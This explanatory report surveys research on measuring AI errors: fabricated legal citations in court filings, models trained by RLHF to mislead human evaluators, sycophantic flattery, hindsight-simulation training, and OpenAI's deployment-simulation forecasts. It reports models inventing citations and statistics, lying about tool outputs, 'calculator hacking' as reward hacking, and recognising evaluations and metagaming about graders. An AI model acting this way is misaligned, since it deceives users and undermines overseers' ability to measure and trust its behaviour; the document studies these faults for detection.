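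Calculating a rate from the count requires knowing how many people file documents written with AI, and estimates vary widely. The Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from near zero in 2022. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers got their figure by calibrating detectors against filings in Charlotin's database, where they could be fairly sure someone had used AI, and against filings from before ChatGPT.

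Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and the total is small compared with the number of documents that courts receive. But the total includes only the fake citations that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. In July 2025, Charlotin suspected that there were "many, many, many more".

### The Princeton experiment

To measure fabrication directly, Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT's default free model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents similar to those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced over 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up every one in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

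The researchers counted a citation as fabricated if it matched no real case or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, one model gave a reference for "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments, so their rates are lower bounds on citation errors.

GPT-3.5 fabricated around 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The experiment doesn't establish why the rate rose, but part of the reason could be that newer models cited less famous cases, which may be harder to remember correctly.

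Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a brief can be almost as likely to contain a fake even when the model fabricates a smaller share of its citations. Suppose an old model cites 5 cases in a brief and fabricates 25% of its citations, while a new one cites 20 and fabricates 6.57%. If the errors are independent, the old model's brief has a 76% chance of containing at least one fake, and the new model's brief has a 74% chance. The reader of the new brief also has four times as many cases to look up.

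The experiment tested only OpenAI's models, and the company has released several since GPT-5.1, so the results cannot confirm or refute Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in late 2026. Checking that would require running the same 92 prompts on the current models, which a developer could do before each release with little work.

### Can a program check the citations?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch the errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what courts had decided in particular cases. Five models looked for the errors in a test set of 390 items, both from memory and with tools for searching legal databases and the web.

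GPT-5 with search tools did best, finding 82.8% of the errors, compared with 63.1% without the tools. Its results depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error | What a checker must do | Share found by GPT-5 with search tools |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the reference | Most |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | Look up the reference and compare names | Most |
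| The page number is wrong | Find the official page numbering | 18.2% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | Search the opinion's text | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | Read and understand the opinion | 84.0% |

GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page numbers because free databases don't include the official numbering. American court opinions are public, but the best-organised collections are commercial, and a single query can cost up to $100. Canada has a free national database, and a tribunal there said a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists.

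False alarms are the larger problem. Only 47.6% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Many false alarms, especially from weaker models, came from real cases missing from CourtListener. Qwen3.5 flagged 66% of citations to these cases as fabricated, while GPT-5 flagged 24%.

In real use, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms, because the researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the citations. If only 6.57% of citations were wrong and GPT-5 raised false alarms at the same rate on correct ones, roughly one flag in six would be right. This is a crude estimate, since the program flags passages rather than whole citations. A lawyer could still find such a checker useful, because investigating a flag takes less time than checking an entire brief, but a judge who struck out every flagged citation would strike out many correct ones.

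The planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than the ones models make on their own. Encouragingly, the checker did find more than ten unplanted mistakes that human lawyers had left in the old briefs.

### Worse models, more use or more checking

In the discovery model, the number of reports depends on how much a system is used, how often it fails and how likely a failure is to be reported. The number of court decisions on fabricated citations depends on the same three things, and a hypothetical example shows how a change in any one of them could double it.

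| | Year 1 | Year 2, more use | Year 2, worse models | Year 2, more checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of these with a fake | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Share of these that a court writes about | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Decisions | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Charlotin's total supplies only the bottom row.

Worse models cannot explain most of the growth in cases. In 2023, free ChatGPT fabricated about a quarter of its legal citations, but the database has only four US entries for lawyers from that year. The fabrication rate then fell by a factor of 20 while the number of entries rose. GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate may have added cases in 2026, but Charlotin had already recorded hundreds before that model came out.

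The use of AI in court documents has clearly increased. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through an AI detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. The Stanford results are a reason not to trust the exact percentages, but the direction is the same in both studies. People without lawyers are the least able to check what a chatbot tells them, and in *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy also show that they brought 16.8% of federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term level of about 11%.

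Checking has probably increased as well, though nobody has measured it. Judges and opposing lawyers have heard about *Mata*, and they can easily confirm a suspicion with free lookup tools. Charlotin's search has also become more thorough, with referrals from readers and automated extraction, so some of the early growth may come from older decisions that he had previously missed.

A court system could separate the three explanations by taking a random sample of filings each quarter and looking up every citation. The sample would show how common fakes are, and comparing it with the judges' decisions would show what share of the fakes the courts notice. A calibrated detector could estimate AI use. The sample would have to be large. If the courts in the invented example received a million filings in the first year, one in 1,000 would contain a fake, so a sample of 3,000 would be expected to include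 about three. A program could do most of the lookups, and people could check any citations it couldn't find.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's suggestion that courts be required to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would make the count of sanctions more complete, but it would still cover only the fabricated citations that courts had caught and punished.

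### Research papers, where somebody checked every reference

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports this kind of audit for scientific papers. It covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate puts the number for 2025 alone at 146,932.

The audit included references that nobody had questioned, so it can be used to estimate how often references are fabricated. Even if all 111 million references had come from 2025, the estimated number of fabricated ones that year would be 0.13% of the total, or about one in 750. The references came from several years, so the share for 2025 must be higher.

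An audit of this kind can mistake real references for fabricated ones. A reference that a program cannot find may contain a typing mistake or point to an obscure report, as with the real cases missing from CourtListener. Failed searches for references from the years before language models provide a useful baseline, since they must have other causes. A sharp rise above that baseline is hard to explain by typing mistakes.

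The fabricated citations were spread thinly over many papers, but were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, in manuscripts that read like AI-assisted writing, and among small teams and early-career authors. An auditor could not see this pattern in complaints, which would tend to be about the papers people read most closely.

Yin also found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fake references. Peer reviewers can look up a reference as easily as a lawyer can look up a case, but they are usually judging the paper's argument and gain little by proving that a reference does not exist.

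### Why courts notice some errors and miss others

Courts find fabricated cases because three conditions coincide. An opponent stands to gain from exposing the fake, and often has a lawyer whose job is to read the other side's filings. The filing and the decision are usually public, so outsiders can also find the error. Checking whether a case exists is quick and gives a fairly clear answer. Hicks describes a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in CourtListener.

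Many more errors can get through when no opponent is there to object. When a person doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may give the other side a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgments. It found major defects in 4% that should have prevented any judgment, inconsistencies in 10% that should have reduced the amount, and errors in 32% that needed correcting before judgment. These were not AI errors, and the only check on them was the court's own review, which every case was supposed to have received.

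An error can also survive because it takes longer to confirm. If a brief cites a real case for something the judges never decided, looking up the citation shows only that the case exists. Somebody has to read the opinion to find the error, and may then have to argue about what the opinion means. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had AI, so a judge who notices a misdescription has little reason to suspect a chatbot.

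Charlotin's entries fit this explanation. Of 50 consecutive entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 involve fabricated material. Sixteen list a misdescribed source, and all sixteen also list a fabrication or a false quotation. Courts seem to notice misdescribed cases, or blame them on AI, mostly after a more obvious fake has made them suspicious. There are exceptions, including a Canadian decision from December 2025 for which Charlotin lists only misdescribed sources.

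In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fake quotations and inaccurate descriptions of the sources it cited. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to having used an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions. The defendants had to write to the court again.

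GPT-5's 84% on misdescribed cases suggests that programs could help find them, if lawyers can tolerate the false alarms. Until many people use such programs, the recent fall in Charlotin's numbers is hard to interpret, because a model that stops inventing cases but still misdescribes real ones would produce fewer entries even if its briefs misled judges just as often.

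## Experiments on people who approve wrong or flattering answers

Nobody knows how many fabricated citations get past the courts, because someone has to look up a citation to find out it is false. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers they already know. They show wrong answers to people who don't know which ones are wrong, and count how many those people accept.

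### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to study models that learn from human approval. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second program that developers have trained to predict people's ratings.

The first task was reading comprehension. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people more than ten minutes to read. In the second task, ten university students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a difficult problem, and they could write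 and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after its training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on general preferences between chatbots and another based on judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

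| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the training had made wrong answers to the same questions more convincing. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators' judgements after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

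The trained model invented statistics that looked relevant and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself halfway through. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on testing them. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to see. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

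With the general reward model, the share of wrong answers that the evaluators caught, which is s in the bound 3/(s × n), fell from 53% to 30%. After 3,000 clean conversations, that drop raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.19% to 0.34%. A developer who measured s on the old version and used it for the new one would report a bound that was much too low.

### Objections to the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding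 good.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both programs the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but their follow-up only partly supports that. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so the newer model or the added reasoning probably mattered too.

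They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they did not retrain the models for the other two set-ups. They suspect that a limit of 384 tokens on each program encouraged the dense code that confused the students.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the criticism on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that developers with less computing power than the largest companies often shorten texts too. They also say they hid the story from the specialised reward model to imitate a busy human rater, who can't check every answer against a long source.

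The objections seriously weaken the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading, but they weaken the measurements of people much less. Even with the passage in front of them, the evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. Chandna and colleagues themselves agree that training on users' reactions has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

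### Experts, assistants and AI judges

Experts miss many errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a group of language models that assess teaching videos. Experts checked the assessments after researchers had planted errors in some of them. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The experts also gave their own ratings, and they changed only 21% of these after seeing a planted error.

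Experts may also overlook kinds of error they do not expect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists judged a system's answers to scholarly questions. They were strict about numbers and technical details, but only one set out to check the citations. The others noticed false ones by accident.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI assistance for people checking facts. People tended to rely too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict together with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Showing the verdict with evidence and reasoning was useful when the verdict was correct, and people then gave the right judgement 86% of the time.

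Many developers use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper than hiring people but has a similar weakness. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Zhou, in which an AI judge passed more and more answers while their true accuracy stayed flat. Even when asked to reason step by step, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers if it had already read them. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. However, this method depends on how well the judge can solve the problem. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is checking, it will approve the mistake.

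### Why flattering answers get good ratings

Personal advice seldom has a known right answer, so researchers need a substitute for one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*) used votes from a Reddit forum where people describe disputes and members decide whether the writer is in the wrong. When the forum had decided against the writer, 11 language models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

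They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the forum had decided against them, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, over eight rounds of live chat. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

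| Measure | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9–15% higher | 9% higher |

In the live chats, flattery raised quality ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

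Participants often failed to recognise the flattery, and described the flattering and critical models as objective about equally often. Stanford University (2026) suggests that the wording may explain this, because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. For example, one user had pretended to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years. The model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

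The main weakness of these experiments is the comparison. Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that they told one live-chat model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the flattery. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the critical model may sometimes have given the bad advice.

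Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral model that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected from an even split. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. In another study, people rated the flattering model well above the neutral one for emotional support, but their ratings of the two models' practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly.

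So people prefer flattery to neutrality, though some of the harm Cheng and colleagues measured may depend on their comparing flattery with something harsher than neutrality. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering model did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral model did. They used different measures from Cheng and colleagues, so the two results don't directly conflict.

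### What approval tests miss

A developer who asked users to choose among the three models would have picked the flattering one. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025 had the same weakness.

More accurate models can get lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini, which put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two flattering versions. They compared these with the default model. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. In another, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

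| Version | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% |

People rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default. They rated the strongly flattering version about as highly as the default, although it gave up almost all its correct answers under pressure. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

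Users in the policy discussions had little chance to notice factual errors, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test. Users may also have rated the objective version lower because of its tone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would knowingly choose a wrong answer, but it does show that a good satisfaction score is poor evidence that a model will maintain a correct answer.

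In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and workplace conflicts, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". They trusted neutral or affirming replies more than critical ones and rated them as more competent, but both ratings fell when the flattery became excessive. An approval test may therefore catch a model that flatters excessively, but it is much less likely to catch one that is slightly too agreeable, which could do more harm because people would trust it.

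A longer test may not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with an assigned model every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering model consistently found it more helpful than users of the neutral model found theirs, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), which a developer who measured only satisfaction with the chatbot would have missed.

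### Judging after the consequences

One possible remedy is to ask people for their opinion of advice after they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a language model simulates them.

In their main example, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between products:

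1. The customer states a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about the options.
2. The customer buys one or decides not to buy.
3. A separate model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K.
4. The evaluator rates the chatbot's service in the light of that outcome.
5. Training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

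With ordinary feedback, the evaluator skips the third step and has to guess the outcome. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement and as 1 if it is the cheapest one that does. Buying nothing scores 0. If the evaluator believes with probability q that the cheapest suitable-looking television has 8K, its expected value is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

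Suppose that none of the televisions has 8K, but the chatbot claims that one does and the evaluator is 90% sure it's right. The false claim then earns 0.8, while an honest answer, after which the customer buys nothing, earns 0, so training on immediate feedback favours the lie. If the world model has the information that the television lacks 8K, it gives the claim a probability of 0 and the lie earns −1. The chatbot can raise the evaluator's estimate by being persuasive, but not the world model's, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

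The researchers used a language model in place of human evaluators during training, then tested the results on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
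| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary approval test would record only the first row, in which the worse chatbot is very slightly ahead. The second row shows the difference for people who bought something. Those who bought nothing got no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could keep its high rating.

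The main weakness of hindsight simulation is that the simulated consequences may be wrong. In the television example, a world model that puts the chance of 8K at 60% gives the lie a value of 0.2, and training still favours the lie. Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes are less dangerous than an evaluator's, because the chatbot cannot cause them. That removes one incentive to deceive, but if the world model consistently overrates a product, the chatbot can still learn to recommend it.

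Shopping is also easy to simulate, because the outcome depends on a short list of features. To simulate what happens after a veterinary clinic uses a dosage card, the world model would have to predict how the drug affects a cat of that weight. If it repeated the card's error of treating pounds as kilograms, it would simulate a healthy cat, and the evaluator would approve the overdose with more confidence than without the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

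### How far this applies to company tests

The exact percentages probably don't apply to current models. Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which were small even in 2024. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks, and these experiments can't show whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder for people to see. Naveed and Fain's results, from a 2026 model, suggest that the gap between accuracy and approval still exists.

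The short time limits probably made the evaluators in the reading task perform worse than a company's expert testers would. The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, so more time might well have helped. But ordinary users who click a thumbs-up may spend only seconds on an answer, and they get no bonus for being right.

A company can also hire better evaluators than those on Upwork. OpenAI's own testers sensed something was off about GPT-4o when users in the A/B test did not. But the 44% catch rate in the *EduPanel* experiment is a reason not to expect too much from expertise alone, although it comes from one unusual task.

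The choice of tasks is the hardest limitation to overcome. To count missed errors, researchers need questions with known answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. A company can check many of those answers automatically. It relies on human judgement mainly for advice, plans and long documents, which often have no answer key, so the share of errors that people miss in them is unknown.

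## Forecasting faults before release with real conversations

Prompts written by a company's staff may not resemble what users ask, and users' approval doesn't reliably show whether an answer is right. Deployment simulation is meant to avoid both problems by replaying the openings of past conversations to an unreleased model. The questions come from ordinary users, as in an A/B test, but no user receives the answers.

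OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details and results, including the unfavorable ones, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
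2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of fault that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developer adds any new fault to its list, fixes the instructions for the language model that grades each kind of fault, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are its forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders score a sample of real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

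Without the freeze in step 4, a developer could adjust a grader after seeing the real conversations and make almost any forecast look accurate.

Deployment simulation lets a company measure before release what it would otherwise measure afterward, so the company could find faults before they reach users. The result also doesn't depend on how likely a fault is to be reported, because the graders read a random sample of replies.

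The invented veterinary company could have replayed a sample of its clinics' recent requests to the retrained model. If 2% of those requests gave a cat's weight in pounds, about 2% of the sample would too, even if nobody had thought to test pounds. But graders would still have to recognise that the dose was wrong, and step 5 does not test whether they can. If they catch only half of the wrong doses in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will match the measured rate, although the true rate is twice as high.

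### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They left out business customers, OpenAI's staff, and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results may not hold for these users and conversations.

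The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the rates of 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concerned harmful replies, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. The forecasts for the earlier releases were made in retrospect.

A developer's simplest question is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI already had tests built from difficult prompts, which were real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared these tests with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three changes of model, 27 cases in all. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

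Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Neither the old nor the new model failed any of those prompts, so the tests did not predict a rise or a fall, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without these three ties, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The ties were still a weakness of the tests, because extremist replies became more than five times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while the test score stayed the same.

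In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts were right 9 times. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so a given forecast is less reliable than 12 out of 13 suggests.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table below shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three that predicted a fall when the rate rose. All rates are per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model.

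| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

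The forecast for lying about tools is impressive. The rate tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of the new one. But a developer could also make a forecast for nothing, by assuming that every rate will stay as it was with the previous model. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If p is the forecast rate and q the real one, the score per turn is

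−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p equals q, and it rises steeply when a developer forecasts almost none of something that then happens often.

The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Calculator hacking accounts for most of the difference, though the simulation's average would still have been very slightly worse without it.

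Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation's forecast was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. That comparison favors the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly wherever the change was large. The simulation was closer in three of the nine categories with smaller changes.

The timing of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the forecasts in the table on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Only the March set was made before the release, and it did not clearly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

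The team also reported correcting two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, both of which had made its own method look better. One was a GPT-5.2 rate copied as 74 instead of 267.7. With the corrections, the simulation's rate estimates beat those from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), a result the team declines to call confirmatory.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as though it had run a search. The user may think the answer is based on sources, though the model never looked any up. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1.

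Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. They replayed GPT-5 conversations to GPT-5.1 and concluded that their automated audit would have found the fault before release. The conversations only had to contain the kind of request that triggered the behaviour in GPT-5.1, whether or not GPT-5 had shown it too.

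This is the best evidence that the method can find a fault nobody has defined, which Jones and colleagues' forecasts from the worst prompts cannot do. But it covers only one fault, a fairly common one, and the team ran the check retrospectively. A stronger test would use several faults and an auditor who didn't know what users later found, and it would count false alarms.

When the researchers audited real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of fault. They argue that this rules out any new kind that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 turns. A fault of that frequency would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 turns, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is at most 0.5%. But this assumes that the audit never misses a fault that appears ten times or more, which may be reasonable for gibberish but is much less plausible for an error that looks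 like a normal answer.

Before it released GPT-5.4, the company already knew about calculator hacking and had a grader for it. Its simulation still predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns, 85% lower than GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's. At 100 million turns a day, a developer relying on the forecast would expect 1,700 cases daily and get 35,200.

To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Because the model and the questions were the same, any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulation. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live service's software. They have since changed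 it, but only a new round of forecasts can confirm that the change was enough.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

OpenAI has written that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intended.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others will grade or oversee it.

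| Source of the conversations | Labelled as tests | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Understandably, most of the real conversations it misjudged involved people trying out the model or wanting help with homework.

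This result is the method's clearest success for a developer worried about evaluation awareness. The gap between 5% and 99% is far too large to be explained by chance or the choice of tests. But the experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations to GPT-5.2. In an actual forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and a capable new model might notice that they don't sound like its own. The detector was also asked to spot tests in general. The method would have faced a harder test if the detector had been asked to tell replayed conversations from real ones.

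### Models that use tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the new model only has to write a reply. Jobs done by an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, are harder to replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job to read files, change them and send requests over a network, and the files have usually changed since the original job. A developer can't safely run an untested model on live systems, because it could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

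OpenAI's answer was to have a second language model play the part of the tools. The researchers took about 120,000 jobs that the company's staff had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex and had GPT-5.5 redo the last stage of each. When GPT-5.5 called a tool, the second model made up a plausible result. To help it, they supplied:

- the record of the original job, so that an identical call could get an identical result
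- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The researchers then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same job and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time with all of the help, which is about what guessing would give.

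That is a large improvement, although a better judge might still see the difference. More usefully, when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's jobs to GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. The simulation also indicated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway, so it evidently did not treat such a forecast as an automatic bar to release.

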